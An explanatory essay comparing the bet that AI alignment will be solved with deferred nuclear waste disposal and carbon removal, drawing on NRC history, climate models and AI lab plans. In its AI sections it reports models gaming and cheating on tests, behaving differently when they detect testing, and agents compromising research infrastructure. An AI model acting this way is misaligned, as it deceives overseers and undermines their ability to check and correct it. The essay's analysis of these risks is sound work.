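# How assuming AI alignment will be solved differs from deferring nuclear waste disposal or carbon removal

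## Relying on a fix that does not yet exist

A deferred fix is a remedy that does not yet exist at the scale needed, but that people rely on to justify creating a hazard now. Governments licensed nuclear reactors before any country had a permanent place for the waste. Many climate plans count on removing carbon dioxide from the air later this century. Companies developing artificial intelligence (AI) are building ever more capable systems without a dependable way to make them do what their developers intend, and they expect to work one out as they go. Critics have compared the three. The record on nuclear waste and carbon removal is some guide to how relying on a future fix for AI may turn out, but it could mislead if AI differs in ways that undermine the comparison.

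### Three hazards and their missing remedies

Used reactor fuel stays dangerously radioactive for many thousands of years. The usual plan is to put it in a geological repository, a site deep underground in stable rock where it can stay permanently without anyone tending it. Until a repository opens, operators keep the fuel in interim storage, first in pools of water and then in dry casks, which are sealed containers above ground.

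Carbon removal means taking carbon dioxide out of the air and storing it durably, for example in forests or in rock. It differs from carbon capture at a power station, which catches the gas before it leaves the chimney. About 2.2 billion tonnes are currently removed each year, according to the climate news site Carbon Brief's summary of *The State of Carbon Dioxide Removal* (2026), a report by more than 50 scientists. *Current levels of CDR* (Smith, Grassi and colleagues, 2026) found that nearly all of this comes from planting and regrowing forests. To have a chance of meeting the 1.5°C target by 2100, the world would need to remove 8.75 billion tonnes a year by 2050. Some plans go further and accept overshoot, which means letting warming pass a target and relying on carbon removal to bring it back down.

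Alignment, the corresponding fix for AI, means getting a system to pursue what its developers intend, even when nothing would stop it from doing otherwise. In *An Alien Mind*, Pachocki (2026), the chief scientist of OpenAI, distinguishes two kinds. "Goal alignment" is whether a system tries to accomplish the task in front of it. "Value alignment" is whether it holds to broad principles when its instructions are unclear or its situation is unfamiliar, and even when it believes nobody is watching. When he discusses the long run, he means value alignment.

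The worry is greatest for superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at nearly all cognitive work. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) acknowledge in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* that researchers dispute what would count as superintelligence and how much danger a misaligned one would pose. There is less dispute about whether anyone can align it yet. Pachocki writes that no lab has solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at full speed for much longer. Alignment is also getting harder to check. Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues (2026) point out in *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*, a report from the safety lab Apollo Research, that models increasingly recognise when someone is testing them and change their behaviour in response. Standard tests recently failed to tell ordinary commercial models from models that researchers had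 deliberately trained to be misaligned.

### The form of the bet

Stripped of their subject matter, all three bets look like this:

1. An activity creates a hazard.
2. No adequate remedy for the hazard exists.
3. The people who run or permit the activity expect a remedy later.
4. The activity goes ahead on that expectation.

The fourth and last step, relying on the future fix, makes the decision a bet. Many activities continue despite unsolved problems without anyone relying on a solution. One way to check for this reliance is to ask what the decision-makers would do if they learned that the fix was never coming. If they would change course, their decision depended on the fix, but if they would carry on anyway, the prospect of a fix was more a reassurance than a reason for the decision.

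By that test the AI case is mixed. In *Research acceleration* (2026), a public account of how it uses its own systems in research, OpenAI admits that it cannot assume alignment will keep pace with capability, and promises to slow or stop work that it cannot make safe enough. It has done so at least once, in the summer of 2026, when it paused part of the training of its newest models for two weeks after its agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) had compromised its research infrastructure. So the decision to continue depends partly on the expectation of a fix, but also on other considerations. Pachocki's strongest argument for training much smarter models quickly is that people will need them as a defence against other AI. In *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, writes that it would expect to slow down or pause if other leading developers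 verifiably did the same, but it thinks a pause by one company alone would accomplish much less.

The older cases also involve mixed motives, since people wanted the electricity regardless of what happened to the waste. People usually have other reasons to go ahead with something hazardous, and the prospect of a later fix only has to make doing so look acceptable.

### Believing it and assuming it

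"Alignment is solvable" can be a belief or a working assumption, and the two commit a planner to different things.

Someone who believes alignment will be solved should give some estimate of how likely that is and revise it as the evidence changes. Someone who puts the chance of success at 80% also has to plan for the 20% chance of failure. Jan Leike, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, writes in *Alignment is not solved* that alignment increasingly looks solvable. He was nervous in early 2025, when heavily trained models were lying and cheating on tests. He grew more confident as later models did better in automated audits, in which one AI system tries to get another to misbehave and a third judges the result. He still considers the hard part unsolved, which is aligning systems whose work people can no longer understand. Other researchers see the prospects differently, as the title of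 *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) shows.

A working assumption needs no such estimate. The tractability assumption, as a policy, is planning as if alignment can be solved in the time and with the effort available, whether or not one believes it. What the planner owes instead is an account of which decisions rest on the assumption and what would make them drop it. Anthropic's *Putting up Bumpers* comes close to this. The plan is to train a model, audit it by many independent methods, trace the cause of any warning sign, rewind the training and try again. It rests on a hypothesis that this loop will probably settle, after a reasonably small number of rounds, on a model that shows no warning signs, and that such a model is very likely to be aligned. The essay's author is not certain of the hypothesis, and the plan includes an exit: if attempts keep failing in consistent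 ways, change plans and try to explain why alignment doesn't seem tractable. (Belief comes into it too. The author also thinks alignment of early human-level systems is likely to be tractable.)

Whether a working assumption is reasonable depends on the decision it serves. Suppose a company gives probability *p* to alignment arriving in time. Going ahead brings a benefit *B* if it does and a loss *L* if it doesn't. Compared with standing still, going ahead is worthwhile only if

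*pB* > (1 − *p*)*L*, which is the same as *p* > *L* / (*B* + *L*).

If the loss would be nine times the benefit, *p* has to exceed 0.9. A researcher deciding whether to work on alignment would lose only the effort if the problem turned out to be intractable. If success would be valuable enough, the work can be worth doing at *p* = 0.05. Even if the researcher and the company agreed about the odds, "assume it can be solved" would be good advice for the researcher but terrible advice for the company. Companies would object, correctly, that this calculation omits the disadvantages of standing still while rivals press on. Including them lowers the *p* required, but the company would still be risking far more than wasted effort.

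### What AI companies expect the fix to be

The plan is mostly to have AI find the fix. Michael Dickens, in *Why would AI companies use human-level AI to do alignment research?*, calls this "alignment bootstrapping". Developers build AI that can do AI research but cannot yet threaten humanity's existence, then use it to speed up alignment research, hopefully by enough to solve the remaining problems. He finds this approach at the centre of both Google DeepMind's and Anthropic's plans. As Bowkis and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute describe it, people first satisfy themselves that an initial system is not scheming, that is, not covertly pursuing a hidden objective. That system then helps align its successor and gather evidence about it, and each successor does the same for the next, up to superintelligence. The hope is that each gap in capability stays small enough for the current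 system to do the research that the next one requires. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028 and says it could also serve as an alignment researcher, though the company does not yet know how to get safely to aligned systems that fully design their own successors. Leike argues that bootstrapping makes the job much smaller, because people need only build a system that is as good as they are at alignment research and that they can trust to do it. Critics, including Bowkis and colleagues, doubt that people could tell good alignment research from research that merely convinces them.

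The amount of carbon removal that already exists can be measured in tonnes, but there is no such simple measure of how much of alignment has been solved. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) gives a partial answer. It describes an experiment on a small-scale stand-in for supervising superintelligence, in which a weak model has to train a stronger one. A score of 0 meant that the strong model did no better than its weak teacher, and 1 meant that it did as well as if it had learned from correct answers. Two human researchers reached 0.23 in a week. Nine copies of Claude, which proposed and ran their own experiments, reached 0.97 after a further five days, for about $18,000.

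That result is striking, but Anthropic chose the problem because it suits automation unusually well, with a single number to measure progress. The best method carried over well to new mathematics tasks (0.94) and less well to coding tasks (0.47). When the researchers tried it on a commercial Claude model with the company's regular training system, it made no statistically significant difference. Some of the copies also tried to cheat, and the researchers had to catch and disqualify those entries. So AI can already do some alignment research, at least where someone can specify what counts as success, but much of the work needed to align a superintelligence has no such measure.

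Meanwhile, companies are handing research over to AI. According to Pistillo and colleagues, Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development by August 2026, up from less than 1% in February, although people still set the overall direction.

### The carbon-capture comparison

*AI Systems of Concern* (Matteucci, Avin and colleagues, 2023) contains an early version of the comparison with energy. It plots AI systems by capability and by "Property X", a cluster of traits that includes acting like an agent, planning far ahead and understanding one's strategic situation. It argues that systems high in both are dangerous, and that developers risk catastrophe if they build them before solving alignment.

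The paper then relabels the chart, replacing capability with the total capacity of the world's power stations and Property X with carbon emissions. A lot of clean generation is harmless, and a little dirty generation does limited damage, but a lot of dirty generation changes the climate. Solving alignment corresponds to perfect carbon capture, which would let people use fossil fuels without the emissions but does not yet exist. Because each response to the energy problem is uncertain, the paper recommends pursuing all three: working on carbon capture, switching to low-carbon sources, and consuming less. For AI, consuming less corresponds to capping how capable systems may become. Switching to cleaner power corresponds to limiting Property X, so that developers build capable tools that don't plan and act for themselves. Alignment research continues alongside, and slower progress or a turn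 towards safer designs would give it more time. Most of the paper is about safer designs.

*AI Systems of Concern* compares alignment to carbon capture rather than carbon removal. Capture works before the harm, as alignment must in the paper's view, while removal works afterwards, on gas already in the air. A climate plan that relies on removal can be late and still do some good, which is less obviously true of a plan to align a superintelligence that already exists. The paper is not about deferral as such, and it doesn't cover what happened to earlier promises of a later fix. Others have taken up that side of the comparison, including the essayist Scott Alexander, who likened OpenAI to the oil company ExxonMobil.

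### What the comparison needs in order to work

Some analogies support firm predictions. For example, engineers can use a fluid model to predict stresses in a planned structure because the equations for the two problems are mathematically similar (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning*). No such equations link spent fuel to AI, so this analogy can offer only looser support. Gentner (2025), in *Analogy*, lists what to check in such cases: the parts of the two situations must line up consistently, the conclusion must not contradict what is already known about the new case, and the conclusion should bear on the question at hand.

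An analogy between the two cases can hold even if they differ in most respects. According to a review of Paul Bartha's book *By Parallel Reasoning* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, the philosopher requires only one relevant shared feature, as long as no critical difference defeats the inference. His example is a buyer comparing two used cars that match in every respect she cares about. It would be irrational for her to prefer one, and a difference in colour matters only if she cares about colour.

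Whether the comparison holds therefore depends on which conclusion someone wants to carry over. In *Overshoot and Recover?*, Bourban worries that counting on large-scale carbon removal later may discourage or delay emission cuts now. The same lesson applies to AI only if the prospect of solving alignment later makes caution now feel less urgent to the people making decisions. A difference between the two cases would matter a great deal if it weakened that effect or changed what happens when the fix fails to arrive, whereas the effect doesn't depend on whether the hazard is a gas or software.

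Three proposed differences are of that more serious kind. First, the difficulty of alignment is said to be already fixed, whatever people now choose, while the success of a repository or of carbon removal depends on future choices. Second, a failed bet on alignment might end in disaster without the visible, gradually increasing harm that comes with stockpiled fuel and rising temperatures. Third, AI developers control both the hazard and the fix, while reactor operators and fossil-fuel companies have largely had to rely on governments or other industries for a fix.

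## What nuclear waste policy and climate scenarios assumed, and what happened

US nuclear regulators left an unusually explicit record of relying on future waste disposal, because courts and critics repeatedly made them write down when they expected it to be available. Climate modellers state in tonnes how much carbon removal their scenarios rely on, so anyone can compare that amount with the amount that exists.

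### The promise behind the licences

In 1977 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the US agency that licenses reactors, turned down a petition from the Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, to determine whether safe disposal of reactor waste was possible and to issue no more operating licences until it had an answer. The NRC replied that the law required such a finding before it licensed a repository, not before it licensed a reactor. But it also said it would stop licensing reactors if it ceased to have "reasonable confidence" that safe disposal would come in due course, a commitment quoted in its *Waste Confidence Decision Update* (2010). OpenAI has since also named a condition under which it would change course.

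Two years later, a federal appeals court considered plans by the operators of two plants, Vermont Yankee and Prairie Island, to fit more spent fuel into their cooling pools. Opponents asked where the fuel would eventually go. The court let the expansions stand but told the NRC to consider whether there was "reasonable assurance" of an off-site solution by the time the plants' licences expired, in 2007 and 2009, and if not, whether the fuel could safely stay where it was.

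The NRC chose to answer for every reactor at once, in what became known as the waste confidence proceeding. In its 1984 decision the NRC made five findings, each in the form of a "reasonable assurance":

1. Safe disposal in a mined geological repository is technically feasible.
2. One or more repositories will be available "by the years 2007-09", with enough room for each reactor's fuel within 30 years of its licence expiring.
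3. Operators will manage the waste safely until then.
4. Spent fuel can stay in storage safely for at least 30 years after a reactor's licence expires.
5. More storage will be available if operators need it.

The date in the second finding matches the years when the two plants' licences were due to expire, which was the deadline the court had asked about. Once the findings were in place, opponents of an individual reactor could no longer argue in its licensing hearing that its waste had nowhere to go.

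Congress had recently passed the Nuclear Waste Policy Act of 1982, which set up a repository programme with a schedule and funding. The NRC thought the Act's main effect was to reduce institutional uncertainty about who would run the programme, who would pay and how states would take part. Public-interest groups replied, correctly, that the Act was too ambiguous to support a forecast of when a repository would open. The NRC itself called its decision "unavoidably in the nature of a prediction" and undertook to review it at least every five years until a repository was available.

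### A date that kept its distance

At its first review, the NRC (1990) moved the expected repository opening to "within the first quarter of the twenty-first century". It explained that naming a year so far ahead would suggest a precision that nobody had, so it would forecast in decades instead. That was reasonable, but the NRC also lengthened the interval between reviews from five years to ten, and a vaguer forecast reviewed half as often is much harder to prove wrong. In 1999 the agency revisited the question and decided that it did not need a full re-evaluation.

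By then the programme depended on one site, Yucca Mountain in Nevada. Congress approved it in 2002 over the state's objection, and the Department of Energy applied for permission to build in 2008. Opponents filed 318 objections, and the NRC's licensing boards admitted 301 of them. In early 2010 the Obama administration moved to withdraw the application and proposed to end the project's funding.

In its next update, published that December, the NRC assumed that Yucca Mountain would never open. It still found reasonable assurance that a repository would be available, but it now gave the timing as "when necessary". In the accompanying rule, which three states attached to the State of New York's *Petition for Judicial Review of Administrative Agency Action* (2011), the NRC explained that the political and social difficulty of choosing a site was outside its control and made it premature to predict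 a date. The agency remained confident that the country could build a repository within 25 to 35 years of a federal decision to do so.

| Year | Expected opening of a repository | Safe storage after a reactor's licence ends |
|---|---|---|
| 1984 | 2007–09 | At least 30 years |
| 1990 | First quarter of the twenty-first century | At least 30 years, counted from the end of any renewed licence |
| 2010 | "When necessary" | At least 60 years |
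| 2014 | No date in the rule | Analysis of 60 years, 160 years and indefinite storage |

In 1984 the repository was expected to open in 23 to 25 years, and in 1990 in up to 35 years. By 2014 the Department of Energy was planning for 2048, which was 34 years away. After three decades of work, the expected wait was longer than at the start. As the opening date slipped, the NRC extended the period for which it considered storage safe.

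Each revision was defensible on its own, because the NRC had new information and changed its forecast accordingly. But it never treated a missed forecast as evidence against its confidence. The 1977 commitment implied that enough bad news would make the agency stop issuing licences, but it did not specify what that news would be, and losing the only candidate site was not enough.

### What "reasonable assurance" leaves out

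Four states, the Prairie Island Indian Community and several environmental groups challenged the 2010 decision and won in June 2012. The outcome depended on what a finding of reasonable assurance can justify.

Reasonable assurance means having good grounds to expect success, without having to be certain. In 1990 the campaign group Public Citizen objected that expert panels still saw large technical uncertainties in geological disposal. The NRC answered that it had never called feasibility absolutely assured, only reasonably assured after a thorough review of the technology. That is a sensible standard for judging whether something will work.

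The NRC also used the finding to justify not examining what would happen if no repository opened. US environmental law requires agencies to consider both how likely a harm is and how bad it would be. An agency may find no significant impact if the chance of harm is "remote and speculative", or if the probability and the harm taken together are small enough. Chief Judge Sentelle (2012), in *State of New York v. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, held that reasonable assurance of success is "a far cry" from showing that failure is remote. Someone who is 80% sure that a repository will open might well claim reasonable assurance, but a 20% chance of failure is not remote.

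In terms of the previous section's inequality, the NRC had argued that *p*, the chance of the fix arriving, was high, but had never worked out *L*, the loss if it did not. The judges also doubted *p*, sharing the challengers' "considerable skepticism" that anyone could overcome the political barriers to choosing a site. They left that question undecided because the NRC's failure to work out *L* was enough to overturn the decision.

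The NRC protested that a study of failure would be an abstract exercise, and that its standard table of the nuclear fuel cycle's environmental effects already covered the subject. Sentelle pointed out that the table itself presumed a repository. The agency apparently had "no long-term plan other than hoping for a geologic repository", he wrote, and if the government went on failing to build one, the fuel would seemingly stay at the reactors for good. The NRC had to assess that outcome. (The court also found fault with its analysis of leaks and fires in storage pools.)

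A regulator with reasonable grounds for expecting a fix therefore still has a duty to explain to the public what would happen without one. AI developers who expect alignment to be solved have the same duty, although no comparable statute requires them to write that explanation.

### A rule that no longer needed the repository

In August 2012 the NRC stopped issuing licences that depended on the rejected rule, though its staff kept reviewing applications. The pause lasted a little over two years. A court ruling caused it, and the agency itself never lost confidence that the waste would be disposed of.

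The replacement, the NRC's *Continued Storage of Spent Nuclear Fuel* (2014), dropped the five findings and relied on an environmental study of three cases: a repository becomes available within 60 years of the end of a reactor's licence, within 160 years, or never. The NRC considered the first case the most likely and the last unlikely. For fuel kept at reactor sites, it rated nearly every impact as small, even with indefinite storage. The exceptions were possible damage to historic and cultural sites and, in the indefinite case, the volume of ordinary construction waste.

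Those ratings assume that someone will replace the casks and storage facilities about once every hundred years, forever, and that regulation of the fuel will continue. How far people can rely on this depends on the fallbacks, but this is a lot to expect of institutions that had just failed to choose a site.

The rule took effect on 20 October 2014. Dillon (2014), in *NRC Rule for Continued Storage of Spent Nuclear Fuel Takes Effect*, reports that the next day the NRC approved the first of the delayed license renewals, a 20-year extension for the Limerick plant in Pennsylvania. The same appeals court, the D.C. Circuit (2016), rejected a challenge to the new rule but noted that the country still had no permanent solution.

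In 1977 the NRC said it would stop licensing if it lost confidence in eventual disposal. After 2014 its analysis supported licensing even if no repository ever opened. The NRC was now more candid about that possibility. But confidence in disposal had gradually changed from a condition meant to restrain the hazard into a forecast with no effect on licensing, and no one had built a repository.

### Where the fuel is now

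The first quarter of the century has ended, and the United States has no repository for commercial spent fuel. The country has more than 90,000 tonnes of this fuel, according to the Department of Energy, and reactors add about 2,000 tonnes a year. If the government began the process in 2026, it would open a repository between 2051 and 2061, based on the NRC's estimate of 25 to 35 years. Germany, which closed its last reactors in 2023, is also still looking for a site. It has about 27,000 cubic metres of highly radioactive waste to place, according to *Finnische Regierung gibt grünes Licht für Atommüll-Endlager*, a report by the German news agency dpa-AFX.

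Finland has gone much further. On 22 October 2026 its government licensed Onkalo, a repository more than 400 metres down in the bedrock of the island of Olkiluoto, as its builder, Posiva, announced in *Historiallinen päätös* (2026). No other repository for spent fuel has an operating licence. Posiva will seal the fuel in iron canisters with a copper shell five centimetres thick, surround them with clay and lower them into holes in the rock. According to World Nuclear News' *Posiva given go-ahead to operate Finnish used fuel repository* (2026), Onkalo may take up to 6,500 tonnes of spent fuel, in about 3,300 canisters, at no more than 60 canisters a year, and the work will probably last into the 2120s.

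Onkalo has not yet taken any fuel under the licence. The Finnish nuclear regulator, STUK, must first carry out a further inspection. In August the company hoped to be ready by the end of 2026, according to the American Nuclear Society's *Onkalo SNF repository passes safety assessment* (2026). But when it received the licence, it declined to give a detailed schedule.

Even this successful project ran late. Posiva applied at the end of 2021, and the government asked STUK to give its opinion by the end of 2023, but STUK did not deliver it until August 2026. In a December 2025 statement, *Käytetyn ydinpolttoaineen loppusijoitus voi alkaa, kun se tiedetään turvalliseksi*, STUK blamed part of the delay on changes Posiva made during the review. Posiva had replaced the clay in its original design and still had to show how the new clay would behave over tens of thousands of years. Environmental groups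 remain unconvinced. Greenpeace's nuclear expert Heinz Smital warned in a statement quoted by dpa-AFX that the copper canisters could contaminate groundwater if they ever fail.

After more than 40 years of preparation, one country, Finland, has a way to dispose of an amount of spent fuel equal to about a fourteenth of the American stock. Posiva's chief executive credited a stable society and a predictable working environment as well as technical expertise, which the United States also had plenty of.

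### How a model comes to choose late removal

The assumption that carbon removal would arrive entered climate policy largely through integrated assessment models, without any agency ever finding reasonable assurance that it would. These are computer models that combine simplified versions of the economy, the energy system and the climate. Researchers typically give such a model a target for 2100, often as a carbon budget, the total carbon dioxide the world can still emit. The model then searches for the cheapest path that meets the target.

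If the target applies only in 2100, the model may exceed the budget in the middle of the century and repay the excess later. That is overshoot, and it is attractive to the model because of discounting. A discount rate shrinks a cost by a fixed percentage for every year that it lies in the future. Suppose that removing a tonne of carbon dioxide will cost $200 in 50 years' time. At a discount rate of 5% a year, the model counts this as

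$200 / 1.05⁵⁰ ≈ $17.

Any emission cut that costs more than $17 a tonne today then looks worse than a plan to remove the same tonne in 50 years. At a 2% discount rate, the same future removal has a present value of about $74, so many more cuts are worth making today.

Modellers discount future costs because people later in the century will probably be richer, and money not spent on emissions cuts now can earn a return elsewhere. The rate they choose strongly affects how much a scenario relies on carbon removal. *The role of the discount rate for emission pathways and negative emissions* (Emmerling et al., 2019) compares rates while keeping the carbon budget at 1,000 billion tonnes and the assumptions about removal technology the same. Lowering the rate from 5% to 2% cut the overshoot from 46% of the budget to 16% and eliminated the need for about 300 billion tonnes of net removal over the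 century. It also raised today's carbon price from $21 to $55 a tonne.

Another assumption in the usual models that favours delay is perfect foresight. The models treat the success and cost of removal as known from the start, so their plans include no spending to guard against removal failing or costing more than expected. A human planner who relied on removal to the same extent would be taking a risk that the models do not represent.

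Reaching net zero requires some carbon removal to balance emissions that are very difficult to eliminate, such as those from aviation and farming. But modellers can choose how much their scenarios rely on it. Joeri Rogelj and colleagues, in *A new scenario logic for the Paris Agreement long-term temperature goal* (2019), proposed limiting peak warming as well as warming by 2100, so that any later removal becomes an explicit choice. Arnulf Grubler and colleagues (2018) found a path to 1.5°C without engineered removal, but it depends on global energy demand falling about 40% by 2050, which is not obviously easier to achieve than removal.

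### The volumes, assumed and actual

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change collected hundreds of these pathways for its 2022 report on mitigation. The ranges below show total removal from 2020 to 2100, in billions of tonnes of carbon dioxide. "Bioenergy with capture" means growing plants, burning them for energy and storing the carbon dioxide underground. "Direct air capture" means using machines to filter carbon dioxide out of the air, then storing it.

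| | 1.5°C, little or no overshoot | 2°C |
|---|---|---|
| Bioenergy with capture | 30–780 | 170–650 |
| Direct air capture | 0–310 | 0–250 |
| Forests and other land (net) | 20–400 | 10–250 |

By comparison, the world currently removes about 2.2 billion tonnes a year, almost all of it through forests. The 2024 edition of *The State of Carbon Dioxide Removal* estimated that all the newer methods together, including bioenergy with capture, direct air capture and biochar (a kind of charcoal added to soil), remove about 1.3 million tonnes a year, less than a thousandth of the total. At that rate, these methods would remove about 0.1 billion tonnes in eighty years. The table's figures for bioenergy with capture alone in 1.5°C pathways range from 30 billion tonnes, roughly 300 times as much, to 780 billion.

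New industries can grow very fast from a small base, so the gap doesn't prove that the scenarios are impossible. The forest figure doesn't prove that they are feasible either, because it counts only the carbon that growing trees take in, while the land figures in the table subtract emissions from land, including those from clearing forests elsewhere. The engineered removal that the scenarios require has barely begun.

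### How bad a gamble

Kevin Anderson and Glen Peters made the best-known criticism of this reliance in *The trouble with negative emissions* (2016), a short article in *Science*, where they called it "an unjust and high-stakes gamble". Removal was the main plan in these scenarios and had no backup, so it could not serve as insurance, which is how its defenders often describe it. If the technology fell short, the world would be committed to higher temperatures, and the decades for cutting emissions would already have passed. They thought the gamble unjust because poor communities that had emitted little would suffer most if it failed, though others had made it.

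They also doubted that carbon removal would work. The plantations in typical scenarios would cover one to two times the area of India and compete with food production and wildlife for land, and power companies had struggled for two decades to make carbon capture pay even on ordinary fossil fuels. They still advised pursuing research and deployment, but they reversed the tractability assumption by recommending that emission cuts be planned on the premise that removal will not work at scale.

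The philosopher Dominic Lenzi concluded in *The ethics of negative emissions* (2018) that the seriousness of the gamble depends on how many emission cuts people put off in a given scenario because they expect removal later. In an invented example, two plans rely on unproven removal to stay within a remaining budget of 500 billion tonnes of CO2. The first emits 600 billion tonnes and removes 100 billion, while the second emits 1,000 billion and removes 500 billion. If only half of the planned removal happens, the first plan exceeds the budget by 50 billion tonnes, which adds about 0.02°C of warming, and the second exceeds it by 250 billion, which adds about 0.11°C.

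Lenzi's point softens the accusation but doesn't refute it, since many of the scenarios Anderson and Peters had in mind did defer a great deal. Critics of AI companies can also use the point to ask how much precaution a company is skipping now because it expects alignment to be solved later, which is a more useful question than whether the company is gambling.

### Does the prospect of removal weaken cuts?

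A climate model defers emission cuts because its designers set it to minimise cost. Governments, companies and voters might defer them for other reasons. When the prospect of removing carbon later weakens emission cuts now, the effect is called mitigation deterrence.

Duncan McLaren tried to estimate its possible size in *Quantifying the potential scale of mitigation deterrence from greenhouse gas removal techniques* (2020). He started from the amounts of removal in published scenarios and considered three ways in which relying on them could backfire:

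- Planned removal takes the place of emission cuts and then fails to arrive, or the stored carbon leaks. He put this at roughly 180 to 840 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide.
- Removal projects cause emissions of their own, for example when companies use captured gas to force more oil out of the ground. This adds roughly 90 to 490 billion tonnes.
- People skip cuts merely because removal seems to be on its way, without any particular plan for it. He estimated that this could affect 17% to 27% of the cuts required, or about 670 to 1,090 billion tonnes.

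Together, the effects could add up to 1.4°C of warming, though McLaren called the estimate preliminary. He could not measure how many emissions cuts people might abandon, so the largest part of the estimate rests on judgement.

In *Confronting mitigation deterrence in low-carbon scenarios* (2021), Neil Grant and colleagues reached a smaller estimate using a different method. When expectations of carbon removal kept displacing emissions cuts throughout the century in their integrated assessment model, the world missed its temperature goals by 0.2 to 0.3°C. They also ran the model without perfect foresight and with a 20% chance that removal would fail. The cheapest plan then cut 2030 emissions by a further 3 to 17 billion tonnes, compared with current global emissions of around 40 billion tonnes a year. This suggests that a planner who thinks a fix is 80% likely to work should act quite differently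 from one who assumes it will.

Experiments on ordinary people give much weaker support for the effect. Victoria Campbell-Arvai and colleagues (2017) had 984 American adults read about different kinds of carbon removal and then asked about their support for climate policy. Reading about direct air capture or bioenergy with carbon capture made climate change seem less threatening, which indirectly lowered support, though in some cases an opposing direct effect partly cancelled this. Reading about reforestation did not lower support in this way, and raised it among conservatives. Christine Merk and colleagues (2016) studied how more than 650 people in Germany responded to a related idea, cooling the planet by spraying particles into the upper atmosphere. Participants who learned about it bought more carbon offsets than the others, apparently because the idea alarmed them.

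These studies are good evidence that news of a possible fix doesn't automatically make people complacent. They are weaker evidence about the decisions that matter most, because an oil company or a finance minister may save a lot of money by believing in removal, while a survey respondent gains nothing. Nobody can observe what governments would have done if the scenarios had never included removal, so the size of the real effect is unknown. Bourban's worry about delay is plausible for institutions with something to gain, but the research has not established it.

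### What both bets got right

The sceptics were wrong about some things. In 1990 Public Citizen doubted that anyone could establish that safe geological disposal was possible, but a regulator has now reviewed a finished repository and judged it safe enough to license. The NRC defines "technically feasible" as possible with existing technology and no fundamental breakthrough, and by that definition its 1984 finding that disposal was feasible has held up. Carbon removal also works. Forests absorb billions of tonnes of carbon dioxide, and since 2021 the Swiss company Climeworks has run a plant in Iceland that captures it from the air for storage in volcanic rock, though the plant's design capacity is only 4,000 tonnes a year.

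Where plans for nuclear waste disposal and carbon removal have failed so far, the cause has been siting, cost or scale. The United States could not get a state to accept a repository. Direct air capture costs hundreds of dollars a tonne or more, and few customers will pay for it. Individual sites can still have unexpected geological problems, and underground storage for carbon dioxide has limits, but people already know how both remedies could work. Nobody has yet discovered how alignment of a superintelligence could work, so AI companies are deferring a harder kind of problem than the NRC was. Even the easier kind was hard to forecast. In 1990 the NRC correctly said that a repository needed no major breakthrough, but it wrongly predicted that there would be a repository by 2025.

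## Is the difficulty of alignment already settled?

Someone who predicts that alignment will be solved is making three claims at once:

1. A workable method exists for aligning the systems that companies are building.
2. Researchers will find it in time.
3. Developers will use it.

Only whether a workable alignment method exists can already be settled, in the sense that our choices cannot change the answer, even if we don't know it. When researchers find a method depends on how many of them there are, what they try and how long they have. Whether developers then use it depends on its cost and on what rivals and governments do. For example, deep disposal of nuclear waste was feasible, as far as Finland's licence can show, but the United States still isn't doing it.

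The Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of the prime numbers, is a clear example of a settled fact. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof he had found with Claude, as Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026). The next day the community around Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof, certified it as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). The proof changed what people knew but had no effect on the primes. A mathematician who called the hypothesis "probably true" in 2025 was describing the evidence, since the hypothesis itself was already true. But the primes did not determine whether the proof would come in 2026 or 2126.

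For decades, mathematicians have published theorems that begin "if the Riemann hypothesis is true, then...", openly stating that they depend on an unproved claim. If the hypothesis turned out to be false, mathematicians would lose some theorems. A company that trains more capable systems because it expects alignment to work out also relies on an unproved claim, but it usually doesn't state that assumption, and far more is at stake if the assumption is wrong.

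The first claim about alignment is vaguer than the Riemann hypothesis. For example, a method that made a system ten times slower might not count as workable. The claim is definitely true or false only once someone has specified the kind of system, the standard of success, and how much overhead is acceptable. After that, the answer doesn't depend on anyone's hopes or effort.

### What nature sets and what people do about it

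In a series of essays on solving the alignment problem, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith distinguishes what is already settled from what is not. He calls the technical facts that determine how hard alignment is the "problem profile". These include which kinds of training lead to scheming by default, which errors in the training signal produce which kinds of misalignment, and how much competitiveness developers lose if they keep an AI's reasoning readable. He describes this profile as uncertain but "set by Nature". People have much more influence over the "competence profile", which is the range of problem profiles that civilisation would handle without disaster.

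Carlsmith illustrates what competence involves by imagining an expedition into a dark cave. Toxic slime covers parts of the cave and gives off poison gas if anything touches it. The explorers have a heat-lamp that melts the slime safely, but only a weak flashlight to find it. The lamp stands for research that makes AI safer, and the flashlight for the ability to judge risk. The explorers' ability to stay put until they have melted the slime stands for restraint in building more capable systems. The amount and position of the slime stand for the problem profile, and the explorers cannot change how much slime was there when they came in.

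The overall risk combines the two profiles:

P(failure) = Σ P(profile) × P(failure given that profile)

The sum runs over every problem profile that might turn out to be the real one. The first factor in each term reflects our uncertainty about which profile is real. Only one is, and new evidence changes only the probabilities we assign. The second factor depends on what people do, so the outcome is still open even if the profile is settled. This factor can be low even for a very bad profile, because Carlsmith counts failure as avoided if we either get the main benefits of superintelligence safely or stay safe by giving some of them up. If no workable method existed, a civilisation that recognised this and held back would not have failed.

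### One unknown fact, several attempts

Suppose, with invented numbers, that there are only two possible profiles. A planner gives a probability of 0.6 to an easy world, in which any serious attempt to align a superintelligence succeeds with probability 0.9. The remaining 0.4 goes to a hard world, in which an attempt succeeds with probability 0.05. A single attempt then succeeds with probability

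0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.56.

Three attempts would all take place in the same world, easy or hard, so their outcomes would not be independent. If they were, the chance of at least one success would be 1 − 0.44³, or about 0.91. The actual chance is 0.999 in the easy world but only 0.14 in the hard world, or about 0.66 overall.

| | Same unknown world | Independent attempts |
|---|---|---|
| A single attempt succeeds | 0.56 | 0.56 |
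| At least one of three succeeds | 0.66 | 0.91 |
| All three succeed | 0.44 | 0.18 |
| The second succeeds after the first has failed | 0.17 | 0.56 |

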